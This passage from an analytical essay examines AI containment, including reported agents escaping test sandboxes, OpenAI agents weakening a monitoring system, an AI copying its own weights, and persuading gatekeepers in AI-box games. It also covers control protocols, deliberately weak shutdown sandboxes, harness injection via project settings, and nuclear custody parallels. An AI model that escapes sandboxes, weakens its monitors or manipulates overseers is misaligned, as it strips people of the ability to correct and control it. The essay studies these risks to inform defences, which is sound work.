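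2. Take any program *T* and any input *I*. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs *T* on *I* in isolation, where it can't affect anyone. If *T* finishes, HaltHarm then does something that harms people.
3. If *T* finishes, HaltHarm harms people. If *T* runs forever, HaltHarm never reaches the harmful step.
4. Applying Harm to HaltHarm would therefore reveal whether *T* finishes. Since *T* and *I* could be anything, Harm would solve the halting problem. Turing showed that this is impossible, so Harm can't exist.

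Alfonseca and colleagues apply this result to a superintelligence by assuming that it could run any program and that at least one of its available actions harms people.

The proof is sound, but it supports a narrower conclusion than the paper's title. It doesn't depend on intelligence, so it applies equally to any ordinary program that can run arbitrary code and do some damage, and companies run such programs in sandboxes every day.

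The proof also rules out only a test that works for every program, and particular programs can be easy to judge. Others can be very hard, and Alfonseca and colleagues give the example of "busy beavers", tiny abstract machines that write as many symbols as possible before they stop. No general method can identify them. When the paper appeared, mathematicians still hadn't settled whether about 40 machines with only five states ever stop. An online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, completed the five-state case in 2024 with a computer-checked proof. A problem with no general solution can therefore be solved in a particular case, but this one took decades, and an AI system is far more complicated than a five-state machine.

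Operators can also avoid the halting problem by setting a time limit. Running a program for a billion steps shows whether it finishes within a billion steps. Predicting harm would still be extremely difficult, because it requires an accurate forecast of how people and the rest of the world will respond. That difficulty would remain even if Turing's theorem were false.

### Refusing whatever isn't known to be safe

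Alfonseca and colleagues require a control strategy to let every harmless action through, and their impossibility result depends on that requirement. A gate that refuses every action is easy to write and never permits harm. A more useful gate permits an action only if it can establish that the action is safe. Such a gate doesn't have to predict what the AI will do. Dispatch by fixed rule works this way, and Moon and Varshney's proof about a small harness covers any action the AI might return.

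Alfonseca and colleagues did consider restrictions of this general kind. They acknowledge that formal verification, which proves that a program has a desired property, works for narrow classes of programs and inputs such as train scheduling. They reject it for a superintelligence, which would be written in a general-purpose programming language and would take in the state of the world through powerful sensors. They think machines would need both to help with problems like epidemics, poverty and climate change. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone could verify the superintelligence itself, but it is less of a problem for an operator who verifies only the gate and assumes the AI is capable of anything.

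Their point about usefulness is harder to answer. Suppose an AI proposes 1,000 actions, of which 990 are safe and 10 are harmful, and the gate can show that 600 are safe. It allows those 600 and blocks all the harmful actions, but it also blocks 390 safe ones, which may well include the most valuable. A gate can check a dose of an approved drug against a table, but nobody can know that a new drug is safe before people have tested it. CaMeL already leaves some tasks unfinished for a similar reason.

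"Safe" here also means only that an action complies with the operator's policy. If the policy leaves out some kind of harm, even a perfectly built gate will let that harm through. Refusing uncertain actions therefore answers the impossibility proof but not Yudkowsky and Soares's argument about Alice, who wants the AI for designs she can't evaluate, because the gate would have to refuse those designs.

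### The AI-box games

Somebody usually has the authority to open the gate, however reliable it is. In 2002, Yudkowsky began a series of role-playing games to challenge people who were sure they would never let an AI out.

One player played a confined AI, and the other was the gatekeeper, who could release it. They talked by text for an agreed time of at least two hours. The gatekeeper had to keep talking but was free to reject even a good argument. The AI player couldn't offer real money or make threats outside the game, and a release counted only if the gatekeeper knowingly agreed to it. The players published the outcome but kept the conversation secret. Yudkowsky played the AI and persuaded the first two gatekeepers to release him. He later reported playing three more games for larger sums, winning one and losing two.

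Three wins out of five are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The gatekeepers were volunteers with an interest in the subject, and letting a pretend AI out of a pretend box had no serious consequences. Because the conversations are secret, nobody else can check whether Yudkowsky's arguments would work on a trained guard. Still, some people who expected to refuse changed their minds within a few hours, and a superintelligence would presumably do better than Yudkowsky did.

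*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a commentary on a RAND paper about containment, suggests the games may have helped convince early AI safety researchers that confinement wasn't worth pursuing. Its author thinks they gave up too quickly, since the human sometimes won, but agrees that a gatekeeper wasn't a robust enough safeguard. The games also tested only an arrangement that operators don't have to use, in which one person talks to the AI for hours and can release it without anyone else's approval.

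### How persuasive current AI is

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides much better evidence, from four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated it again. A control group chatted about something non-political.

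The elite debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. After losing to the AI, 43 of them returned for about eight hours of coaching. During the coaching, they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their own earlier conversations.

| Human persuaders | Average shift they caused, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
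|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

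The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it supplies. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable factual claims it made fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. An operator could impose similar limits at the harness by capping message length and delaying replies. This might bring today's models down to the level of a very good human persuader, but a superintelligence might not need as many words to persuade someone.

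Participants could hardly tell when the persuader was giving them false information, which is especially bad for any safeguard that depends on a person checking an AI's claims. The share of claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' impression that the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were also about as persuasive as accurate ones.

When the researchers contacted participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This decline is more reassuring about lasting changes in public opinion than about containment, because a gatekeeper needs to stay persuaded only long enough to open the box.

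The experiments didn't test gatekeepers, though. The participants had no instructions to resist and nothing to lose by changing their minds. Among those who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, but agreeing with a policy is far easier than breaking a rule at work. Hackenburg and colleagues show that AI is already more persuasive by text than human experts, so it is plausible that a superintelligence would be too. No one yet knows how well training and strict procedures would protect a gatekeeper.

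### When the operator writes the rules

Greater intelligence helps in a game only if the rules allow a winning move. A superintelligence would beat any human at chess, but it couldn't beat a careful child at noughts and crosses, because a player who knows the right replies can always force a draw.

People who want to control AI through its harness can answer Yudkowsky's chess comparison by pointing out that the operator, unlike a chess opponent, decides what the AI can see, which actions it can take and how long it runs. The operator can also pause the AI between steps, restore it to an earlier state and run it again to see whether it behaves differently. A human hacker can practise on a copy of the target at home, whereas a confined AI has to experiment where the operator can watch. But if the sandbox uses open-source software that was in the AI's training data, the AI may already know a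 good deal about it.

This reply assumes that the operator knows the rules actually in force. Noughts and crosses has nine squares, so a computer can check every possible game. An operating system has millions of lines of code, and a flaw in any of them may add a move that nobody wrote down, as the flaws in OpenAI's package service did. The reply also assumes that the operator will keep the game small even when a larger one would be more profitable. An agent that can only issue capped refunds is close to noughts and crosses, but one that has a shell or designs new medicines is much closer to chess.

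### Limits that apply to any intelligence

In the RAND report *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, Vermeer and Heitzenrater look for safeguards whose strength comes from mathematics or physics. They hypothesize that reliable protection against a superintelligence is feasible, though they don't claim that perfect protection is possible. They want to treat a superintelligence as security engineers treat any other attacker, by specifying what it can do and designing defences that stop it, slow it down or expose it.

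In one illustration, Alice and Bob want to exchange a message that an AI called AIvan is trying to read. They add protections as AIvan becomes more capable. They move their keys offline, shield their equipment against radio leaks, and switch to encryption that should withstand quantum computers. At the final stage, when AIvan can discover new physics, they use a one-time pad.

A one-time pad combines the message with a random key of the same length. Suppose the message is 1011 and the key is 0110. Wherever the key has a 1, the sender flips the corresponding digit of the message, which gives 1101. AIvan intercepts 1101. The same text would have resulted from the message 0000 and the key 1101, and each of the sixteen possible messages goes with exactly one key. Since every key is equally likely, the intercepted text contains no information about which message was sent, and even a superintelligence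 could only guess from what it already knew.

Most other encryption offers less certainty. A 256-bit key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, and a machine testing a billion billion of them per second would need more than 10⁵¹ years to try them all. But a superintelligence might find a faster method, and nobody has proved that none exists. No such method works on a one-time pad, provided the key is truly random, the defenders never reuse it, and AIvan never sees it.

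The last condition limits how much the pad can help a sandbox. The pad can protect a secret that the AI doesn't need, but an agent that repairs a program has to read the program. Somebody also has to store the keys and use them correctly, and a superintelligence would probably attack that person or the storage rather than the mathematics.

Vermeer and Heitzenrater accept that an AI might get around technical safeguards by persuading people, but point out that persuasion is uncertain and that a failed attempt may expose the AI. They suggest requiring several people to authorise an action, or splitting a secret among them. Suppose the AI has a 30% chance of persuading each of five people, independently. If all five have to agree, it succeeds only about 0.24% of the time. If each of them also has a 35% chance of reporting the attempt, there is about an 88% chance that at least one does. But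 an operator worried about illness or lost keys might require only three of the five to agree, which would raise the AI's chance of success to about 16%.

The assumption of independence is again doubtful, because an argument that persuades one person may persuade the rest. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the AI's advantage over human persuaders held in 45 of the 49 groups examined, so choosing guards with different backgrounds and opinions might help less than an operator hopes.

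The commentary on the RAND paper casts doubt on whether existing safeguards are good enough. It points out that the Stuxnet worm got past an air gap, and that an AI could defeat cryptography or a shielded room by manipulating the people in charge of them. RAND also calls for defenders to re-evaluate their security repeatedly, but they might not have time if AI improved very quickly. These are strong objections to the idea that current practice is sufficient, but weaker objections to the main hypothesis, because in each example the barrier fails where people or data cross it, and better procedures might prevent some of those crossings.

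The RAND paper is mainly about protecting infrastructure from attack by an AI, which is a different task from keeping the AI inside a sandbox. As *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* points out, this kind of defence would work regardless of who built the AI or whether they tried to confine it. But the defenders would have to secure everything an AI could use to cause a catastrophe, including weapons, power stations and water supplies, whereas a sandbox operator has to secure only one system.

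### An AI that wants to be switched off

In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) would give the AI the primary goal of being shut down and make useful work only its secondary goal. He develops this idea from earlier papers by other researchers.

The AI runs inside two sandboxes, one within the other. The outer one is as strong as possible. The inner one is deliberately weaker, and an AI that gets out of it finds a simple button that shuts it down. While the AI can't get out, it does useful work instead. If it becomes able to get out, it presses the button, and its developers learn that it was more capable than they thought. The escape argument treats an unknown flaw as the operator's worst problem, but here the operator adds flaws on purpose, hoping a dangerous AI will use them first.

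For this to work, every dangerous ability has to open the inner sandbox. If the developers are worried about the AI getting unrestricted access to the web, they can set up a public web page that triggers the shutdown as soon as anyone visits it, and tell the AI about it. If they are worried about manipulation, they can provide puzzles about what other people are thinking, which should be easier than manipulating a real person. Conitzer prefers puzzles that an AI will either solve at once or never solve, because otherwise society might come to depend on an AI that shuts itself down years later.

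He also gives an informal proof that developers who use this method will never create a dangerous AI, provided that four assumptions hold. He represents an AI by a list of scores, one for each ability. For every dangerous list of scores **c**, there must be a strictly lower list **a** such that:

- an AI with scores of **a** or above can get out of the inner sandbox
- before building anything with scores of **c**, the developers will test an AI with scores **b** that lie between **a** and **c**
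- that AI will choose to get out and press the button immediately
- the developers will then stop building stronger AI.

For example, suppose that only hacking and persuasion matter, and that an AI would be dangerous if it scored 80 in hacking and 60 in persuasion but could leave the inner sandbox with scores of 50 and 40. Developers who test an AI with scores of 65 and 50 will see it shut itself down, and they can stop there. If they instead go from a model with scores of 45 and 35 to one with 85 and 70, they get no warning. The proof also fails if an AI can be dangerous through persuasion alone and the only way out of the inner sandbox requires hacking.

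Conitzer presents the proof as a way to make the difficulties explicit, and he acknowledges that its assumptions are strong. Unlike ordinary containment, his proposal depends on what the AI wants, because it assumes that the AI will press the button. Developers can't yet be sure that a model will pursue the goal they give it and nothing else. Even an AI that wanted to be shut down might delay to finish its other task first, or do something drastic to make sure nobody ever switched it on again.

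The assumption that developers will stop is at least as doubtful. A company whose most valuable model keeps shutting itself down would be tempted to strengthen the inner sandbox until the shutdowns end. Conitzer warns that an arms race could develop in which developers do this repeatedly, each time removing the warning that the inner sandbox was meant to provide.

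## Who controls the harness

Containment seems to depend on who controls the harness, because every method needs somebody with the authority to set limits who also wants to keep them. Conitzer's shutdown button, for example, works only while the developers leave the inner sandbox weak, and a refund cap works only while the shop keeps it in place. One way to test the claim is to keep the model the same and change who runs it.

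### Five parties with different powers

Several parties usually have some control over a commercial agent, although "operator" suggests a single person or company. The table shows what each party can typically change when a business builds an agent on a model hosted by the model's developer.

| Party | Tools | Policy | Credentials | Logs | Stopping the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | offers tools that run on its own servers | sets terms of use and filters requests | decides which accounts can use the model | keeps records of requests to its servers | can suspend the account or withdraw the model |
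| Cloud provider | decides which models and services to offer | limits who can use them and in which regions | manages access to the machines it rents out | records account activity | can suspend the account or switch off the machines |
| Business customer | chooses tools and writes its own | writes rules for the tool calls it carries out | decides which keys and passwords the agent gets | keeps its own records | can end the session or shut down its sandbox |
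| Individual user | attaches folders and add-ons, where permitted | approves or refuses exceptions | may lend the agent personal logins | sees what the product displays | can interrupt the agent |
| Outside evaluator | chooses them for tests it runs itself | sets it for those tests | uses what the company supplies | reads what the company shares | can stop only its own tests |

A developer has the most control over agents it runs itself. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a model for long-running tasks after seeing failures its earlier tests had missed. The company restored limited access after adding monitoring of whole runs and giving users more visibility and control.

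When an outside customer runs the harness, the developer can't correct a bad rule in it, but it can cut off the customer's access to the model. Ansari (2026) reports in *Beyond Training*, a study of ways to govern AI models in use, that Anthropic's usage policy allows the company to slow down, suspend or close an account. The harness can't continue its loop without new output from the model, though a command already running in the customer's sandbox may carry on until the customer stops it.

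An individual user often controls only what an employer leaves open. In Cowork, for example, company administrators can restrict which folders users attach and which locally installed add-ons they use. Anthropic also gives each Cowork session its own token with reduced permissions, so cancelling the agent's access doesn't lock out the user.

An outside evaluator may control the harness or only read records from it. METR and Redwood Research investigated OpenAI's July incident afterward, using material that OpenAI gave them. Irregular ran the test of Meta's model and made the configuration error itself. Hiring an independent tester to run a test therefore adds another party whose sandbox has to be sound.

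### Who supplies the sandbox

Ansari compared the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon as it stood on 22 May 2026. All four vendors described ways to authorise and sandbox tool use, but only OpenAI offered a sandbox as a separate product. The other three mostly explained how customers could build one. Anthropic's shell tool, for instance, defined the form of a request, but the customer had to supply the environment where the command ran.

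If that is right, three of the four vendors left the boundary around model-written code to customers who might know little about security. But the finding seems too strong for Anthropic and Google. Anthropic's *Cloud environment setup* describes a hosted sandbox that gives each session a fresh Linux container. Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview* gives the service that includes this sandbox a version label dated 1 April 2026, seven weeks before Ansari's copies of the documentation. Google Cloud's *Managed Agents API on Agent Platform sandbox environment* also describes a managed sandbox, which holds no general credentials for the customer's project, only tokens for the directories the customer has attached. Ansari's own entry for Google lists usage limits for a code-execution sandbox.

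Customers can either use the vendor's ready-made harness, with the option of using its sandbox too, or build their own loop on the vendor's basic interface. Those who build their own loop usually have to provide a sandbox themselves, and Ansari's finding still applies to them.

A customer can also combine the vendor's harness with its own sandbox. Anthropic's security notes for self-hosted sandboxes make the customer responsible for hardening the sandbox and restricting its network access. Anthropic doesn't inspect or verify the software the customer puts in it. An open network connection was enough to cause several of the 2026 breaches, and a customer who left one open couldn't rely on Anthropic to notice.

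### One agent under two sets of rules

Anthropic's *Self-hosted sandboxes* shows how two companies can share control of one agent. Anthropic runs the model and the agent loop, while the customer runs a program called a worker on its own machines. The worker collects each command the model requests, runs it locally and sends back the result.

Either the customer or Anthropic can stop the agent. If the customer shuts down its worker, no more commands run, and if Anthropic halts the loop, no more requests arrive. This is better for containment than letting only one company stop the agent, provided that both are monitoring it.

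The companies don't share information as evenly. The inputs and outputs of every tool call pass through Anthropic's service, which stores the session's history. A customer that keeps the sandbox in-house to protect its files therefore still sends Anthropic whatever the commands print. The customer can retrieve and delete the history. Anthropic describes the history as append-only, meaning the service adds entries without rewriting earlier ones, so somebody can later reconstruct the whole run. Customers who want more control can host the entire Managed Agents service.

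The division also depends on where the customer stores its keys. Anthropic tells customers to keep the key they use to create sessions off the worker's machine, because the agent's commands could read it. An agent with that key might be able to start new sessions in the customer's name, which is one of the operator's powers.

Tools that run on Anthropic's servers run outside the customer's sandbox. Suppose a bank puts its agent's sandbox behind a firewall that blocks the internet, then turns on web search. The firewall has no effect on the searches, and the bank's harness normally cannot refuse one. The bank still decides whether to turn the tool on. According to Anthropic's *Server tools*, the bank can also cap the number of uses and give Anthropic a list of websites to allow or block, but Anthropic's software enforces those settings.

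The one exception is when the model calls one of Anthropic's tools and one of the customer's at the same time. Anthropic then waits for the customer's result before running its own tool, so the customer's harness can inspect the pending request and refuse to continue. Anthropic seems to have designed this for scheduling, so a customer shouldn't rely on it as a safeguard.

OpenAI's tools for building agents have a similar gap. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails*, a customer can write checks that run before and after a tool call, but only for tools that the customer has defined as functions, not for tools that OpenAI hosts or the built-in tools for running shell commands, operating a computer and editing files. The shell is the hardest tool to write rules for, and OpenAI recommends pausing for human approval of its commands instead, which leaves a person who may be approving requests all day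 as the main safeguard.

Timing can also weaken a customer's rules. By default, OpenAI's check on the user's request runs alongside the model, so the agent may already have used a tool before the check rejects the request. Customers can make the check finish first, but this slows the response. When several agents work in sequence, the input check runs only for the first agent and the output check only for the last, so a customer who assumes that one rule covers every step has less control over the agent than they think.

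### Open weights

In all these arrangements the developer keeps the weights. If the developer publishes them instead, whoever downloads the model writes the harness. The developer may have required approval for risky commands in its own product, but the downloader can leave that requirement out.

Ansari distinguishes three places where a control can be placed: the model's weights, the harness and the provider's platform. For example, training can teach a model to refuse certain requests, the harness can enforce a sandbox or a rule about tool calls, and the platform can apply account limits, separate filters and suspension. Somebody who runs the model on their own machines does not use that platform and supplies their own harness. They can also train the model further to remove its refusals, and Ansari cites earlier research showing that this is possible.

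In Foreign Policy's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, Bruce Schneier describes the harness as containing an agent's controls and guardrails. He points to Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released for anyone to download, and says it performs about as well as its American competitors. He argues that nothing can stop someone who wants to use it for a cyberattack.

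Schneier argues that keeping the best models private wouldn't help much, because a good harness can make up for a weaker model. The Czech company Aisle reproduced the vulnerability-finding results of Anthropic's Mythos with a smaller, cheaper model in a more sophisticated harness. Schneier estimates that any American technical lead is only a few months. He concludes that attempts at control are "all futile", including export controls, mandatory kill switches, restricted access and pauses in research. Most of them apply in only one country, and most don't affect models that people run locally.

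He also argues that restrictions hurt defenders. Hugging Face couldn't use OpenAI's or Anthropic's leading models to analyse the July attack, because both companies limit what their models will do in cybersecurity. It used a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, instead.

Schneier argues convincingly that once the weights are public, neither the developer nor any single government can control what everybody does with them. But some of the measures he lists could still delay harm, and a delay of a few months might be enough to repair many of the flaws that a new model can find.

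His conclusion also doesn't apply to containing a particular copy. A hospital that runs Kimi K3 can put it in a sandbox, give it two harmless tools and switch it off at night. Moonshot published the weights, but that doesn't reduce the hospital's control over its own copy. A customer who rents a model can disconnect only the sandbox from the internet, while the hospital can disconnect the inference host too. If the hospital rents its hardware, the cloud provider can also stop the copy.

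This reply is less reassuring when applied to a superintelligence. If 5,000 organisations downloaded one and 99% of them contained it perfectly, 50 copies would still be running without adequate containment. An operator that contained its own copy would still be exposed to those 50. For a model with public weights, containment would require every holder to succeed, including those who don't want to contain it.

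A stolen copy has the same effect as a released one, because the thief writes the harness and the developer can't suspend the thief's account. Theft is worse in some ways, because the developer may not know about it and defenders don't get access to the model, as they would after a public release.

An AI that copied its own weights onto hardware it controlled could write its own dispatch rules and issue its own credentials, so no person would control the harness. A developer that wants to remain the operator therefore has to protect the inference host at least as well as the sandbox.

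### How control passes without anyone deciding

A stranger can briefly take over part of a harness. Claude Code used to act on a project's files before asking whether the user trusted the folder, though Anthropic has since fixed this. In the simplest case, a settings file in the project made the harness run a command at startup, so the project's author could run that command on the user's computer before the user had agreed to trust the folder.

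In this attack, the harness accepted instructions from someone with no authority over it. The model didn't have to produce anything, so a better-behaved model would have made no difference. Nor was the user careless, since they hadn't yet been asked to approve anything. Anthropic now advises developers of similar products to treat opening a project as cautiously as a request from the internet.

Control can also pass to someone else after a user makes a sound decision to approve a tool. A user can inspect a tool installed on their own computer and keep it at a fixed version. If the tool runs on another company's server, that company can change what the tool does at any time. Anthropic continually reviews the tools in its own directory and recommends treating all others as untrusted.

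Control can also pass to an AI less visibly, when it writes the software that is supposed to limit it. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. This self-reported figure covers all kinds of code, and it doesn't show how much of the harness Claude wrote or how closely people reviewed it. But Anthropic's harnesses are part of its software, so Claude has probably written some of the code that restricts it. In October, two OpenAI agents weakened parts of an internal monitoring system during coding tasks, according to Reuters' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*.

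People still control a harness written by an AI if they understand the code and can reject it. This gets harder as the amount of code grows, and a reviewer might miss something like Carlsmith's example of fifty small weaknesses, each harmless alone. If a superintelligence wrote the code, the reviewer would be in much the same position as Alice, who builds designs she can't fully evaluate.

Moon and Varshney's method could help, because a proof about a finished harness is valid no matter who wrote the code. People would still have to choose the policy and understand it well enough to know that the proof covers what they care about. They would also need a proof checker that the AI hadn't altered.

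### What control secures

OpenAI's July incident is a hard case for the claim that containment depends on who controls the harness. OpenAI developed the models, held their weights, ran the harness, supplied the sandbox and chose to run the tests with reduced safeguards. Its agents got out even though no other party limited its control.

So controlling the harness isn't enough to contain an AI. Whoever controls it can set limits, change them and stop the agent, but the limits may still be inadequate. A company can hold every power in the table and still overlook a software flaw, misread a warning or remove a limit that it later turns out to need. OpenAI's control did matter afterwards, when it let the company shut down the internal model.

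It also doesn't ensure that the holder wants any limits. Ansari rated twenty mechanisms for governing AI in use, such as output filters, access controls and sandboxes, against adversaries with different roles and resources. Thirteen were adequate against a user with few resources. Against a state that runs models on its own infrastructure, none was adequate and seventeen were plainly inadequate.

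These ratings are mostly one person's judgement. A second rater checked how ready seven of the mechanisms were for use and agreed exactly on five, but didn't check the ratings against adversaries. Still, the mechanisms overall protect the operator from users much better than they protect everyone else from the operator, because most of them are part of the platform and its owner can turn them off.

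### How an outsider could check

People outside a company can't see from an agent's behaviour who controls it. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, propose following one consequential action from start to finish. Suppose a booking agent cancels a passenger's flight by mistake. An investigator would ask:

- who gave the agent permission, and for what
- which tool call cancelled the flight
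- what record of it exists
- whether anybody could have stopped it before the cancellation
- who checked the result, other than the agent itself
- how the company can restore the booking
- where the passenger can challenge the decision.

For each question, the investigator can also ask which company had the power to act. The airline may have written the cancellation rule, while the AI developer holds the log and a cloud provider can shut down the machine. The investigator would learn more about who controls the agent from these answers than from a statement that a human is "in the loop", and would also find any power that nobody holds.

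Public documents rarely contain enough to answer all seven questions. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 research papers, technical documents and similar sources about agents. Of these, 40 clearly showed control over tool use and 37 clearly showed records of actions. But only six made clear where somebody could intervene, four described a check independent of the agent, two covered recovery, and one explained how to challenge an action.

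The researchers chose sources with detailed descriptions of harnesses, so the sample isn't representative. A company may also have safeguards that it doesn't publish. The result is therefore weak evidence of how many agents lack these controls, but it shows how seldom an outsider could confirm them from public material. Even a complete log doesn't help the people affected by an agent's actions unless they can see it in time to respond, and Shi and DiFranzo warn that detailed logs can become a substitute for accountability.

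Documents can also be wrong, so an outsider would want technical evidence. One method is remote attestation, in which a protected area of a processor measures the software loaded into it and signs the measurement. The outsider checks the signature, then compares the measurement with that of software they have already inspected. If the two match, the inspected software is running on that machine.

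Ansari describes attestation as a way to confirm which model is running, but the same idea could apply to a harness. None of the four vendors offered attestation through their model interfaces, although the underlying technology is already sold. Ansari expects vendors could add it within two or three years. Attesting a harness would show which one is running, but not whether it has flaws. A state might also be able to compromise the signing keys.

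Signed model output provides weaker evidence. Anthropic signs its models' reasoning, and Google also signs tool calls, so each company's servers can detect whether someone altered the text before sending it back. Outsiders can't verify these signatures. Even if they could, a signature on a tool call would prove what the model requested, but not what the harness did next.

An outsider could also ask a company for a demonstration, such as stopping a running agent, and note who has to act and how long it takes. This would test a power that documents only describe. But demonstrations and attestations cover only the machines that a company chooses to show, so they can't rule out another copy of the weights running elsewhere, in a harness that nobody has offered for inspection.

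## Where the comparison with nuclear custody holds and where it fails

People who want governments to take charge of advanced AI often point to nuclear weapons, which states have kept under guard for eighty years. Whoever looks after a warhead has to keep it away from outsiders and make sure that the soldiers who handle it can use it only on a valid order. The operator of a dangerous AI model has much the same two tasks, so some nuclear methods may be worth copying. Others work only because a warhead is an inert object that stays in storage.

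### Who held the bombs

On 13 July 1945, three days before the first nuclear test, an American general signed a receipt for the bomb's plutonium. The US Department of Defense's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978) treats this as the first formal transfer of a weapon's nuclear parts, from the scientists at Los Alamos to the Army.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 took the bombs from the Army and gave them to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a new civilian agency, though the president could order the AEC to hand weapons to the armed forces. Military leaders objected that they couldn't be ready to use bombs they didn't hold. The AEC's scientists answered that the bombs were too complicated for soldiers to maintain. In July 1948, during the Soviet blockade of Berlin, Defense Secretary James Forrestal asked President Truman to transfer the stockpile. Truman refused,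 calling custody "the proper function of the civil authorities".

During these arguments, a military committee defined custody as accounting for the weapons, protecting, inspecting and repairing them, and making them available for training and scientific study. These duties didn't include deciding to use a weapon, which only the president could do, whoever held the bombs.

Civilian custody was weaker in practice than on paper. At one storage site, about 500 military personnel did most of the inspection and maintenance alongside 11 AEC employees. In 1950 Truman sent bombs without their nuclear parts to bases abroad, and in 1951 he gave the military a small number of nuclear parts as well. President Eisenhower transferred many more, but in 1955 he kept the AEC as custodian of the largest weapons, even on bomber bases and ships, where the AEC stationed civilians to look after them. That proved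 impractical at sea, so in 1956 the AEC made the commanding officers its custodians, which meant that the same officer represented both the agency meant to hold the weapon and the service meant to ask for it.

Eisenhower ended this arrangement in 1959, when the military took custody of about 82% of the stockpile. The AEC gave up the rest in 1967. By then the time available for a decision had fallen from hours to minutes. The US Department of Defense records that the last transfer saved 36 jobs and $293,000 a year.

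Wellerstein (2012), in *The Custody Dispute Over the Bomb*, attributes the end of civilian custody to many small decisions, which followed from the worsening Cold War, less determined AEC commissioners and new weapon designs. Early bombs had a removable nuclear core, so the AEC could keep the core while the military kept the rest. Later designs sealed the core inside. Wellerstein points out that the designers could have kept the parts separable if civilian custody had been the priority. AI developers face a similar choice when they decide whether to keep credentials and policy outside the sandbox, because it is hard to give two parties separate control of something built as one piece.

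### Locks on the weapon

By 1962 the United States had spread nuclear weapons across Europe, and allied forces were to deliver some of them. President Kennedy's order of 6 June, *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (The White House, 1962), required a coded lock called a permissive action link on every nuclear weapon assigned to NATO commands, whether American or allied troops would use it. The lock prevents anyone from arming the weapon without the right code.

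Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had listed four things such a lock might do, each harder than the one before:

- stop a single mentally disturbed person
- meet the legal and political requirements of American control
- stop American or allied troops from using the weapon without permission during a crisis or a battle
- make the weapon useless to a group or a foreign power that seized it.

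He thought that existing safeguards already partly achieved the first. The last would need further research, probably into weapons that would destroy themselves if somebody tried to bypass the lock. He estimated that equipping all the weapons would take until August 1964 and cost $23.4 million.

Commanders could keep the code at any level of command. If a distant headquarters held it, troops who seized the weapon couldn't arm it. The weapon was as ready as one without a lock if the American officer beside it held the code, but its protection depended on that officer. In *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (2004), the computer scientist Steven Bellovin says the locks guard against enemy countries, terrorists, rogue American troops and allies, and that the allies were the original reason for them.

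Later locks used longer codes and allowed only a few wrong attempts, after which some disabled the weapon. A four-digit code has 10,000 possibilities and a twelve-digit code has a trillion, but the limit on attempts matters more, because someone with five guesses at a random four-digit code has a 1 in 2,000 chance of opening the lock.

### Always and never

The military wants a weapon that always works when the president orders its use and never works otherwise. People who study nuclear command call this the always/never dilemma, because most measures that help with "never" add something that can fail when the order comes. The introduction to the US Department of Defense history describes quick reaction and swift release as incompatible with the requirements for safety.

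The two-person rule addresses "never" by requiring two authorised people for any task that could give one person control of a weapon. In a Minuteman missile launch centre, for example, two officers compare the order they receive with a sealed code from a safe that neither can open alone. They then turn keys that are too far apart for one person to reach both.

In an informal post, *When your security is too secure* (2025), Bellovin says he has read that launch officers independently found a simple way for one person to turn both keys. The military later added coded switches to guard against misbehaviour by the launch crews.

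According to Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, the Air Force set those codes to eight zeros and left them that way until 1977 because it feared that the real codes might not be available in a war. The Air Force told Congress that nobody had ever used such a code to enable a Minuteman missile, but that doesn't settle the matter, since nobody has ever launched one in war. Bellovin's *The secret code is 00000000* (2004) adds that the switches were a separate system from the permissive action links, so the story isn't about the locks that Kennedy ordered. If Blair was right, the people in charge of a working lock made it useless because they cared more about always being able to launch.

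### Six warheads in the wrong place

In August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota prepared twelve cruise missiles for a flight to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana. The Air Force was retiring the missiles, and all twelve were supposed to carry dummy warheads, but six carried nuclear warheads.

The crews who removed the missiles from storage, moved them and loaded them onto a B-52 bomber all skipped checks that would have revealed the mistake. Before take-off, an airman inspected only the missiles on the side of the aircraft that held dummy warheads. The bomber stood overnight without the guards that nuclear weapons require and flew to Louisiana the next day. It stood there for hours before anyone noticed that it carried six nuclear warheads, about 36 hours after they had left storage.

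The warheads weren't armed, nobody tried to steal them, and nothing exploded. As far as anyone knows, every lock on them would have worked. But the Air Force had lost track of the weapons and left them without proper protection, failing in the first two duties on the 1948 list.

The misconfigured AI tests at Anthropic and Meta in 2026 failed in a similar way. The testers believed they had closed the network connection, just as the airmen had believed the warheads were dummies. No one had to defeat a barrier in either case. Extra checks, like extra layers around a sandbox, help only if they fail independently, and a crew that assumes an earlier crew has checked adds almost no protection.

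### Which part corresponds to which

Model weights resemble a warhead because they are the valuable and dangerous part and do nothing until somebody connects them to other equipment. The harness resembles the locks and the chain of authority because it determines which requests take effect and with whose permission.

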